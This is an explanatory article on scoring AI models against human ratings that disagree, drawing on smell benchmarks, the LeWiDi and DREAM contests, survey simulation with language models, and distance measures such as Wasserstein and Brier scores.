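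The New York retests of strength are a more realistic example, with a median correlation of 0.36 between two people and 0.66 between one person's two visits. The best model that gave everyone the same answer would have a correlation of about 0.60 with a person's ratings (the square root of 0.36). A model that also predicted each person's lasting perceptions could reach about 0.81 (the square root of 0.66). An evaluator who treated 0.60 as the limit would wrongly conclude that there was nothing left to learn about individuals.

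### Would another study find the same averages?

Splitting a panel in half shows what would happen with different raters, but both halves sniff the same samples and answer the same questions. *Beyond Predictive Accuracy* (Huang and Sun, 2026) also compares two separate studies, using the averages from Keller and Vosshall's 55 raters and from 1,119 people in the German study by Bierling and colleagues.

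They first placed each molecule in a three-dimensional space using its average ratings for strength, pleasantness and familiarity, so molecules with similar ratings on all three scales were close together. They then measured the distance between every pair of molecules and checked whether two groups of raters ranked these distances similarly.

| Comparison | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the New York panel | 0.743 |
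| Two halves of the German panel | 0.855 |
| New York and German panels, 63 shared molecules | 0.331 |
| Chemical models and the New York panel | 0.019 to 0.056 |
| Chemical models and the German panel | 0.033 to 0.158 |

A shortage of raters probably explains little of the gap between 0.331 and the split-half figures. A standard correction for the remaining noise would raise 0.331 only to about 0.37. Huang and Sun suggest that differences in the participants, the procedure and the way each study combined its ratings may all have contributed.

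Differences in method may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that New Yorkers' average pleasantness ratings carried over well to nine other cultures. Huang and Sun's measure also includes strength and familiarity, which probably depend more than pleasantness does on how diluted the samples are and what participants know. Unlike the researchers in the nine-culture study, Huang and Sun also did not choose molecules to cover a wide range of pleasantness.

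Huang and Sun stress that none of the human figures is a ceiling on model performance. An evaluator should still choose carefully which one to compare with a model's score. The 0.743 is relevant to a claim about predicting the New York averages. Agreement between studies matters too for a claim about how molecules smell to people in general, because a model could predict one study's averages perfectly without predicting the other's very well.

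Disagreement among raters probably doesn't explain the chemical models' low scores either, because the two halves of each panel agreed with each other much better than the models agreed with the panels. Two of these models were trained on large collections of written chemical structures, and the other two were conventional chemical descriptions. None was trained on smell. Taleb and colleagues also tested one of the trained models, MoLFormer, as one of their three. Adding it to the conventional descriptions reduced the average error in predicting strength in New York from 13.369 to 13.368 points out of 100. Huang and Sun limit their conclusions to such general chemical models, because models made specifically for smell might do better.

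### What does it mean to beat the median rater?

The best-known model made for smell is the Principal Odor Map, which researchers at the start-up Osmo, the Monell Center and elsewhere published in 2023. Monell's press release *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* (2023) describes how they tested it. The model was trained on about 5,000 molecules with descriptions from the fragrance industry. Fifteen raters, trained with reference samples, then smelled 400 odorants and judged how well each of 55 words applied.

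According to the paper, as quoted in Envirotec's *AI bridges the olfactory gap* (2025), the model's description was closer to the panel's average than the median rater's was. The press release makes the stronger claim that the model predicted the average better than any single rater. It adds that the model beat the average rater on 53% of the molecules, or about 212 of the 400.

This was an impressive result for molecules the model had not seen before, but it doesn't mean the model could smell better than people. The raters were trying to describe what they smelled, while the researchers judged them on how close their descriptions came to the average. Someone with an unusual set of receptors could describe a smell accurately and still get a poor score.

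A model can easily win this contest on the two-group panel, where the mean rating is 3.3 and the median rater is 1.7 points away from it. A model that answered 3.3 would beat all 100 raters. A model that answered 2 would disagree with the majority by calling the smell unpleasant, but it would still be closer to the mean than the median rater is. The more raters disagree, the further a typical rater is from the mean, and the easier that rater is to beat.

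Beating the median rater is therefore most informative alongside a ceiling and a comparison with small panels. TasteBench includes both. Thomas and colleagues estimate that their best model's score of 68.3% is about as good as the average of two raters. A model at that level could still save a small company money, since many small companies test recipes on only three to five of their own staff.

A model and a panel can also disagree because a sample is impure, and averaging over more raters doesn't correct this. A chemist on the Principal Odor Map team checked 50 of the samples and found significant impurities in a few. One smelled buttery because of traces left over from making the molecule, which explained why the raters' description differed from the model's.

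### Osmo's claim of human-level smell

In November 2026 Osmo's founder, Alex Wiltschko, claimed that the company's newest model had reached "human-level olfactory intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. According to Le Fil IA's *Une start-up de l'olfaction affirme que son nez artificiel à base d'IA* (2026), a more detailed, AI-written summary of the same report, Wiltschko claimed that the model detects smells and tells them apart as well as an average person, and creates them about as well as a junior perfumer. Osmo also said that it had recently beaten the in-house perfumers of a large consumer goods company.

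The company has far more data than the researchers had in 2023. Le Fil IA reports that Osmo has collected over 10 million human labels with the help of about 70 trained raters, whereas public databases contained fewer than 200,000 descriptions of smells.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. An evaluator can test whether a model tells smells apart even if people describe them differently, because two vials either contain the same mixture or they don't. Which of two perfumes is better depends on who judges them, but neither summary reports how many people judged the contest with the perfumers or how divided they were. Both note that some people are unconvinced by Osmo's claims.

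### Right answers made from averages

The Olfactory Perception benchmark from Makri and colleagues tests general-purpose language models in a similar way. The correct answers to its questions about strength and pleasantness come from panel averages, and the minimum gap of 10 points helps ensure that these answers do not depend on who was on the panel.

A panel's average ratings are much more likely than one person's ratings to put two molecules in the order of their true averages. Suppose people's ratings of each molecule have a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure) and the two true averages are 10 points apart. A new panel of 49 people would put the molecules in the order of their true averages about 98% of the time, but about 39% of individuals would put them in the opposite order.

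The best overall score was 64.4%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This is the average of its scores on eight very different tasks:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Does the molecule have a smell? | 92.0% |
| Which food or other source has this mix of molecules? | 80.0% |
| Which word best describes the smell? | 77.7% |
| Which molecule smells stronger? | 74.9% |
| Which molecule smells more pleasant? | 74.3% |
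| Which receptors does the molecule activate? | 51.1% |
| Which of 138 words apply? | 38.9% |
| How similar do two mixtures smell? | 26.0% |

Only some of these tasks involve much personal judgment. Whether a molecule activates a receptor is a laboratory result, so a low score there has nothing to do with disagreement between raters. The model scored 26% on the similarity of mixtures, about what it would get by guessing among the four options. These differences aren't visible in the overall score alone. The models that Makri and colleagues tested now have stronger successors, so these scores are an outdated guide to what AI can do.

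Makri and colleagues compare the models with chance and with specialized smell models, but not with individual people. The figures from Taleb and colleagues allow a rough comparison. When the language models rated molecules from 0 to 100, their best correlations with the panel's averages were about 0.60 for pleasantness and 0.55 for strength. For an individual New York rater, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.53. The comparison somewhat favors the models because the benchmark's pairs leave out many close calls, but it still suggests that a language model could predict the panel's average about as well as a typical panel member.

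The models probably did this by drawing on what people have written. They scored about 7 percentage points higher on average when the question gave a molecule's common name instead of its chemical structure. Written descriptions of a well-known molecule such as vanillin already combine many people's impressions. When the target is an average, a model that recalls those descriptions may have an advantage over a person who relies on their own sense of smell.

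## How is a model scored against a distribution of answers?

A model may predict the two-group panel's mean of 3.3 without capturing the split between the groups. An evaluator can test for this by having the model predict the whole distribution of responses. Xu and Jurgens find that research on disagreement is moving towards such predictions. The evaluator then needs to measure how far the predicted shares are from the real ones, and the choice of measure can change which model scores best.

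### Five measures of distance

Let t<sub>k</sub> be the share of raters who gave answer *k*, and p<sub>k</sub> the share that the model predicted. Developers train language models by minimizing cross-entropy, which is also a common way to score predictions:

−Σ t<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>

Cross-entropy is high when the model gave a low probability to an answer that many raters chose. It is infinite if the model gave zero probability to an answer that anyone chose. A perfect prediction scores above zero unless the raters are unanimous. Subtracting the perfect prediction's score from the model's gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

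Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite scores by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, m<sub>k</sub> = (t<sub>k</sub> + p<sub>k</sub>) / 2:

½ Σ t<sub>k</sub> log(t<sub>k</sub> / m<sub>k</sub>) + ½ Σ p<sub>k</sub> log(p<sub>k</sub> / m<sub>k</sub>)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no answer in common.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the shares, and Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences:

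Brier = Σ (p<sub>k</sub> − t<sub>k</sub>)²

Manhattan = Σ |p<sub>k</sub> − t<sub>k</sub>|

None of these four measures depends on the order of the answers. If everyone answered 5, a model that predicted 4 would score as badly as one that predicted 1. Wasserstein distance does take order into account. It is the smallest average number of points by which we would have to move the predicted ratings to turn them into the real ones. If P<sub>k</sub> and T<sub>k</sub> are the predicted and real shares of ratings at *k* or below, then

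Wasserstein = Σ |P<sub>k</sub> − T<sub>k</sub>|

This assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 3 to 4. It also makes no sense for answers without an order, such as which word best describes a smell.

The table compares three models' predictions for the two-group panel, in which 30% of raters answered 1, 10% answered 2, none answered 3, 20% answered 4 and 40% answered 5. The first model always predicts 3, the second always predicts 5, and the third is an uninformed baseline that gives each rating a 20% probability. Cross-entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, and lower is better for every score.

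| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Brier | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | infinite | 1.00 | 1.30 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Always 5 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 20% for each rating | 1.61 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The real shares | 1.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Always 5" scores much better than "always 3" on Manhattan distance, because 40 people answered 5 and nobody answered 3. The two tie on Wasserstein distance, because "always 3" is one or two points off for everyone, while "always 5" is right for 40 people but four points off for another 30.

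The uniform guess beats both on every measure, although it contains no information about the odorant. Spreading out a prediction is an easy way to score well on an item that divides raters. On an item that everyone rated 5, the uniform guess would do badly, with a Manhattan distance of 1.6 and a Wasserstein distance of 2.0. An evaluator who tests mainly divisive items should therefore report the uniform guess's score.

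Some informed models also score worse than the uniform guess. Suppose a model predicts 10, 30, 0, 40 and 20%. The prediction is right that 60% will like the smell, 40% will dislike it and nobody will be indifferent, but it understates how strongly people feel. Its Manhattan distance is 0.8, worse than the uniform guess, while its Wasserstein distance is 0.4, better than the uniform guess by 0.1 points. Wasserstein distance seems the more sensible choice for ratings on a scale, since this model's prediction is clearly informative about the panel. But because the margin is so small, an evaluator who cares about the split should also check the 60–40 division directly. Scoring only the mean and spread, as in the group part of the DREAM challenge, would not show that nobody answered 3.

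### Why small panels make good models look bad

The real shares usually come from a small sample of people. Suppose exactly half the population likes an odorant. If five people rate it, they can't split evenly, so a model that correctly predicts 50% cannot get a perfect score. The table shows the average Manhattan distance for this model and for one that wrongly predicts an 80–20 split.

| Number of raters | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
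|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model (50–50) | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Wrong model (80–20) | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The correct model is ahead by 0.52 with 100 raters but by only 0.25 with five, so an evaluator with five raters per item needs more items to be sure which model is better. Comparing scores across datasets is also risky, since a model can seem to do worse on one dataset only because fewer people rated each item.

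With very few raters, Manhattan distance can favor the wrong model. Suppose 60% of people like an odorant, but only one person rates each sample. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split scores 0.8 if that person likes it and 1.2 if they don't, for an average of 0.96. A model that predicts that everyone likes it scores 0 or 2, for an average of 0.8. Lower is better, so the model that predicts no disagreement wins. The problem is smaller with five raters, but if 70% of people like the odorant, predicting 80% still gives a slightly better average score than predicting 70%.

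Brier scores and cross-entropy don't have this flaw. On average, a model always scores best by predicting the population's true shares, even with one rater per item. Both are therefore safer for small panels, as long as the evaluator keeps cross-entropy finite. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that a rater gave, which the evaluator can prevent by, for example, setting a minimum probability for each answer.

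### More items or more raters?

Most evaluators can afford only a limited number of ratings. With 1,000 ratings, they could collect one for each of 1,000 comments or 100 for each of ten. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this choice to judging a restaurant by having 1,000 people each try one meal or having 20 people each try the same 50 meals.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the choice in *Forest vs Tree*, the study behind that article. They created artificial raters whose answers followed the patterns in five real datasets. One simulated model answered exactly as the human population did, and another did so with some random noise added. The researchers then varied the number of items and ratings to see when an evaluator could reliably tell that the first model was better.

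The next table gives the smallest budget that worked when noise made up 30% of the second model's distribution, and the number of ratings per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Dataset | Comparing majority answers | Comparing distributions (Manhattan) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
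| Offensiveness of comments in 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Adding items usually helped more than adding raters when scoring against majority answers, but scoring against distributions usually worked best with well over ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few, but that about 1,000 well-planned ratings can be enough.

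However, 1,000 ratings at 140 per item cover only seven comments. Seven are enough in the simulation because the worse model is equally noisy on every comment. A real model might predict disagreement about swearing well but disagreement about religion poorly, and seven comments could easily miss this. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the human raters did, so part of the benefit of large panels may come from the extra model answers. These are cheap to collect, and unnecessary if a model states its distribution directly.

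The best design also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Large panels were best for showing that one model was better than the other, but for the datasets in the table, five to seven ratings per item gave the most precise estimate of how much better it was. Pandita and colleagues could not afford to collect new ratings to check any of their results.

Earlier findings are consistent with the idea that the right balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depends on the measure. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice each. But two ratings give very little information about a distribution. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using a fixed budget to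 collect as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings on each of more items.

These calculations become less favorable once they account for the same people rating many items. If a strict rater judges 50 conversations, their strictness affects all 50 ratings, which therefore contain less information than 50 ratings from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeatedly drew samples of real ratings, with and without keeping track of who gave each one.

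In the toxicity data, where groups of raters each judged a batch of 20 comments, accounting for which ratings came from the same rater raised the number of ratings needed to compare majority answers from 500 to 2,500. In the data on chatbot safety, 1,000 ratings were still enough to compare distributions, but the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100. An evaluator can make this correction only if the dataset records which ratings came from the same person.

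### The LeWiDi-2025 contest

The main public contest for predicting disagreement is Learning With Disagreements, or LeWiDi. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The contest used four datasets:

- For sarcasm, four to six people rated each of 7,036 replies from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely).
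- For irony, people judged whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. There were 18,778 exchanges in nine languages, with about five raters for each.
- For paraphrase, the same four people rated 500 pairs of questions from −5 to 5 by how closely their meanings matched. "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" received −3, −1, 4 and 5.
- For inference (whether one sentence follows from another), the organizers reused the 500 pairs and four raters from *VariErr NLI*.

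The inference task used the raters' first answers, including those they later rejected as mistakes. To do well, a system therefore had to predict people's errors as well as their considered opinions.

Teams in LeWiDi-2025 could predict the response distribution, each rater's individual answers, or both. Earlier editions scored distributions by cross-entropy. The organizers dropped it because Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it had counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan distance was more suitable when only two answers were possible. In the two-group panel, for instance, cross-entropy oddly gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.28, and a single misplaced zero makes the score infinite. LeWiDi-2025 used Manhattan distance for irony and inference, and Wasserstein distance for the two datasets with rating scales.

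For individual answers on the rating scales, the score was the average distance between the system's prediction and the actual answer, as a fraction of the scale's length. For the other two datasets, it was the share of answers the system got wrong. The baseline gave every item the same prediction, based on what was most common in the training data.

| Dataset | Distribution: best system | Distribution: baseline | Individuals: best system | Individuals: baseline |
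|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The best systems did far better than the baseline on paraphrase and inference. These two datasets were easier in one respect, because a system had to learn the habits of only four people, who had also explained their answers in writing. The three leading systems for individual answers all used those explanations, which the other two datasets lacked. The paraphrase and inference test sets contained only 50 items each.

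Irony was much harder. The best system got 71% of individual answers right, compared with 68% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. The distribution score of 0.422 is better than it looks, because even a perfect model scored against five raters would average between about 0.26 and 0.375 on items whose true split was between 80–20 and 50–50. The contest's data do not show the true splits, so nobody can say exactly how much room for improvement is left.

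Opt-ICL, a system built on a large language model, won overall. Its developers trained the model on more than 40 datasets containing disagreement, then on the contest's own data. When it predicted a rater's answer, its prompt contained as many of that person's earlier answers as would fit. Opt-ICL then tallied the individual predictions to get a distribution, as did the second- and third-place teams. A much smaller model, twinhter, won or tied for first on both paraphrase and inference.

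A system could also produce a good distribution without predicting individuals. The team PromotionGo trained its system to minimize Manhattan distance directly, without using any information about the raters, and tied for first on irony.

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), one of the leading teams, found that their language models often predicted full agreement on exchanges that seem straightforward but divided raters. In one example from *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, a post recalled that a rupee was once a day's pay, and someone replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the raters thought the reply was ironic. The team suggests that it may be impossible for language models to reflect human disagreement completely. That is a large conclusion to draw from a few examples, especially since their own system could imitate some raters' distinctive habits, such as giving unrelated questions a 0 instead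 of a negative score.

Averaging several predictions from the same model can improve its score. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict each distribution ten times and averaged the results. On the sarcasm training data, this reduced the Wasserstein distance from 1.00 to 0.91. They also had another model grade the reasoning behind each prediction and kept only the prediction with the best grade, a method that works well in mathematics. This gave 1.01, no better than a single attempt. Picking the prediction closest to the raters' answers would have given 0.51, so at least one of the ten predictions was often good, but the grades did not identify which one.

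### Using majority answers only where people agree

Evaluators don't have to use distributions for every question. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tested models that can process video on 300 TikTok posts related to a 2024 election in the German state of Saxony. People had answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. If Krippendorff's alpha for a question was at least 0.667, the researchers scored the models against the majority answer. Otherwise they scored them against the distribution of answers, using the Brier score and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

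Raters agreed well enough about whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). They agreed less about whether it was meant to entertain through sensation or parody (0.55), whether it was intolerant (0.48), and whether it encouraged reflection (0.38).

The largest models usually did best or nearly best on the two questions with majority labels. On intolerance, the medium-sized model did best in both families the researchers tested. For example, the Brier score was 0.17 for the medium-sized Gemma 3 and 0.31 for the largest. The researchers conclude that benchmarks based on consensus can overstate what models can do. The evidence that size itself hurts is weaker, since the largest Qwen 2.5 VL model did best on the two questions about entertainment and reflection.

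On the question about sensation and parody, all six models did worse than guessing. They scored between 0.26 and 0.38, while a model that always answered "50%" could never score worse than 0.25 on yes-or-no questions with the version of the Brier score used here. Part of the reason may be that the researchers ran each model only five times and treated the share of "yes" answers as its prediction. A model that gives the same answer five times appears to predict that everyone agrees, even if it would have predicted a split when asked for percentages.

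Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer applied their rule to whole questions, not to individual posts, so the "disagreement" questions include posts that everyone considered intolerant, and the "agreement" questions include some posts that divided people. Sorting each post separately would be more precise, but a handful of raters can easily agree by chance about a divisive post.

### Sampled answers and stated percentages

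Opinion surveys have much larger panels than most rating datasets. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues used surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center to build OpinionQA, which tests how closely a model's answers match the public's. Durmus and colleagues built a similar dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, for opinions around the world. Some researchers consider matching a population in this way an ideal, called distributional pluralism.

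An evaluator can get a distribution from a language model in two main ways. One is to ask it the survey question many times, perhaps telling it to imagine being different people, and tally the answers. The evaluator can also predict this tally by reading the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The other way is to ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer. The two methods can produce very different distributions.

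In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A all 200 times. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 78% of the time. Yet it described the 70–30 distribution correctly when asked to.

That last task is easy because the instructions contain the percentages. The test on 100 questions from OpinionQA is more informative. GPT-4o was given descriptions of 100 people, including their age, education and political party, and answered as each of them. The total variation distance (half the Manhattan distance) between the tally of its answers and the public's real answers was 0.46. When GPT-4o was asked directly for the percentages, the distance was 0.22.

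In a smaller test, the model answered the same question 50 times for the same imagined person, and in 57% of cases its answer never changed. This would be realistic for an individual with a settled opinion, but a description of someone's age, education and party fits many people who disagree. If the model gives the same answer for all of them, it loses the variation among them.

### Does post-training narrow the answers?

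Language models first learn to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train these base models further to follow instructions and give helpful answers, a step called post-training. Several studies have found that post-training makes sampled answers less varied.

Jang and colleagues asked OLMo-2, an openly released model, to draw from five specified distributions at each stage of its training. The average total variation distance from the targets was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after it learned from example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training does not always increase the distance. A Qwen2.5 model that received extra training on code did about as well as its base model, while the version trained to follow instructions did much worse.

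*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Across seven datasets and three model families, the instruction-tuned model was further from the target distribution in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

Post-training does not seem to remove what a model knows about disagreement. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on 59 economics questions from a Pew survey. The models had to match the answers of Americans overall and of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. To sample opinions, the researchers had the models answer in their own words, as if in an interview, and used another model to sort the replies into the survey's four options. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers.

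| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

A uniform guess scored 0.582. The two larger post-trained models did worse than this when the researchers sampled their answers, but clearly better when the models stated percentages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.267, but the researchers collected only stated percentages from it.

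Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Their sampled answers for groups such as Democrats and Republicans were about twice as far apart as those of real members. Base models made the groups too similar, with differences about 70% of the real size. Grief-Albert and colleagues could not test whether the most capable models follow the same pattern, because companies don't release the base versions. Their data came from a single 2019 survey, and public opinion may have changed since.

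The right method depends on the claim being tested. A company that wants to know how many customers would dislike a smell can ask a model for percentages. But someone who asks a chatbot for its opinion gets a sampled answer. A chatbot that accurately states that 40% of people hold a view, but never expresses that view when asked for its opinion, would pass a test of its stated percentages and fail a test of its sampled answers.

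### Can the spread be restored?

Sorensen and colleagues developed Spectrum Tuning to restore the variety by changing the model's training data. They collected more than 90 tasks with many acceptable answers, such as survey responses, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training example describes a task and then lists answers to it. The model learns to predict only the answers and trains on each example once, which encourages it to learn how common each answer is instead of memorizing the answers.

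The researchers tested the method on datasets that they had not used for training. These are the Jensen–Shannon divergences for GlobalOpinionQA:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Over all seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning was significantly better than the base model in ten of the 21 comparisons, no different in ten and worse in one. These scores leave out a practical advantage of Spectrum Tuning, because Sorensen and colleagues ignored any probability that a model gave to text that wasn't a valid answer when they calculated the divergence. Base models gave about half of their probability to such text, compared with less than 10% after Spectrum Tuning.

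So the narrowing is largely avoidable, at least in models of this size. But the new models generally did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability, so developers cannot yet simply replace their usual post-training with this method. Opt-ICL, the LeWiDi winner, also used the method as a first step, but it improved the results only for irony.

Jang and colleagues tried to reduce the error without changing the model, by varying the wording of the question and the order of the options each time they asked it. This reduced the distance between the model's answers and the public's on OpinionQA by 21%, to about 0.36, which is still much worse than the 0.22 achieved by asking the model for percentages.

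### When a matching shape is misleading

A stated distribution can match a population's by accident. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared the percentages stated by a post-trained Olmo model with survey results from 66 countries and regions. The model wasn't told which country to consider, and its training data contained almost no Mongolian text, yet Mongolia was its second-closest match. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so an even spread of guesses fits them well. As with the two-group panel, a good score may not reflect any knowledge of the people surveyed. Two distributions with similar shapes can even have different most common answers.

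A model could also pick 60 members of the two-group panel at random and predict that they like the odorant and the other 40 dislike it. Its totals would match the panel's exactly, but on average it would be right about only 52 people. A model that predicts that everyone likes the odorant is right about 60 people but misses the split.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found a similar conflict in simulated surveys. For one question, the researchers gave Google's Gemini a formal survey prompt and mentioned each person's political party first instead of last. Agreement with the real people's answers rose from 0.476 to 0.510, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but the Wasserstein distance from the real distribution also rose, from 0.103 to 0.126. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so this question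 is only weak evidence that the order matters. It still shows why someone who adjusts a prompt to improve one score should also check the other.

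## Can a model be scored against each person or group?

A model can match a panel's distribution and still be wrong about most of the people on it. Suppose a model of the two-group panel (30 ones, 10 twos, 20 fours and 40 fives) predicts the fours correctly, but predicts a 5 for the 40 people who disliked the smell, and 30 ones and 10 twos for the 40 people who rated it 5. Its totals match the panel's, so its distance from the real distribution is zero. But its predictions are off by four points for 60 people and by three points for 20, an average error of 3.0 points per person.

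| Prediction | Wasserstein distance | Average error per person | People predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right shares, wrong people | 0 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 3 for everyone | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 5 for the 60 who like it, 1 for the 40 who don't | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70 |

The model in the bottom row is given only each person's group, yet its predictions are never off by more than a point. The third column shows per-person scoring, which compares the model's prediction for each rater with what that rater said. This is the relevant score for judging whether a model can pick a perfume for a particular customer. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), a study of language models, uses the same average error.

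### The DREAM contest

The DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge scored predictions for individuals and for the whole panel on the same data. *Predicting human olfactory perception from chemical features of odor molecules* (Keller, Gerkin and colleagues, 2017) describes how 22 teams worked with 49 people's ratings of 476 molecules. People rated each molecule's strength, its pleasantness and how well it matched 19 words such as "garlic" and "sweet". The teams also got 4,884 chemical features of each molecule. They built their models on 338 molecules and checked their progress on another 69, and the organizers kept the ratings of the last 69 hidden for the final test.

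*DREAMTools* gives the scoring rules. For the contest on individuals, the organizers:

1. Correlated each person's predicted and actual ratings across the 69 molecules, separately for each attribute.
2. Averaged the correlations over the 49 people, which gave one figure for strength, one for pleasantness and one for the 19 words together.
3. Shuffled the molecules at random many times to see what correlations chance would produce.
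4. Turned each figure into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it beat chance, and averaged the three z-scores.

For the panel contest, they did the same with the mean and standard deviation of the 49 people's ratings, then averaged the six resulting z-scores.

The best models' correlations were much higher for the panel than for individuals:

| Attribute | Individuals | Panel |
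|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Pleasantness | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 19 words, on average | 0.21 | 0.55 |

The winning z-scores were 34.18 for individuals and 8.87 for the panel, but they are not comparable and don't show that individuals were easier to predict. With 69 molecules, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.12. Averaging over 49 people makes this about seven times smaller, so even a modest average correlation is many standard deviations above chance. The high score for individuals shows that the models were certainly better than guessing, not that they predicted individuals well.

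Scoring by correlation also ignores how people use the scale. Li and colleagues point out that one volunteer spread strength ratings evenly from 0 to 100, another preferred 100 and a third stayed around 50. A model could predict ratings 30 points too high for the third volunteer on every molecule without lowering its correlation. Ignoring such errors is sensible if the aim is to predict how things smell to people, but not if someone needs the actual ratings.

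A bigger drawback is that a model can do well in the contest on individuals without predicting any differences between them. In the earlier example of ten odorants, all 100 people agree about eight and split 60 to 40 on the other two. A model that predicts the majority's answers for everyone has a correlation of 1 with each of the 60 and 0.67 with each of the 40, for an average of 0.87. An evaluator should therefore also report the score of a model that makes the same predictions for everyone. Only an improvement over that score shows that a model has learned how people differ.

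The volunteers had rated 20 of the molecules twice, and Keller and colleagues used the correlation between a person's two ratings to estimate the upper limit for a model. For every attribute except "burnt", they could not statistically distinguish a leading model's correlation from this limit, and they concluded that the model was close to the theoretical optimum.

Like the ceiling for TasteBench, this limit is too low because it comes from comparing two noisy sets of ratings. If the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, a model that predicted each person's lasting perceptions exactly would have a correlation of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with their ratings. With only 20 repeated molecules, finding no difference is also weak evidence that none exists. Keller and colleagues saw much room for improvement in predicting individuals.

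They also tested whether their results applied to new people. Models trained on 25 of the volunteers consistently predicted the average ratings of the other 24, and a model trained on all 49 predicted the average ratings of 403 other people. These tests used averages, so they don't show how well a model could predict one new person's ratings. A smell researcher who had worked with Keller and Vosshall wrote on the blog First Nerve (2017) that the study had given perception "short shrift" compared with chemistry.

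### Why the winner relied on other people's ratings

Li and colleagues won the contest on individuals with a method called a random forest. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts molecules by a series of questions about their features. They built a separate forest for each person and attribute, 1,029 in all. But they did not train a person's forest on that person's ratings alone. For each molecule, the forest learned to predict

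y = α × y<sub>person</sub> + (1 − α) × y<sub>panel</sub>

Here y<sub>person</sub> is the person's rating and y<sub>panel</sub> is the average of all 49 people's ratings. Suppose the panel's average rating of a molecule for "garlic" is 40. With α at 0.2, the target for someone who answered 100 is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52, and the target for someone who answered 0 is 32. Their targets differ by only 20 points, although their ratings differ by 100.

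Li and colleagues tried different values of α and were surprised that 0.2 worked best, which meant predicting a person's ratings mostly from everyone else's. Using only the person's own ratings gave the worst results for the 19 words.

Part of the reason is noise, which largely cancels out in an average of 49 people. If we want to estimate a person's lasting perception of an item that they have rated *n* times, and we know the panel's average, the best weight to put on their own ratings is

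w = Var(δ) / (Var(δ) + Var(e) / n)

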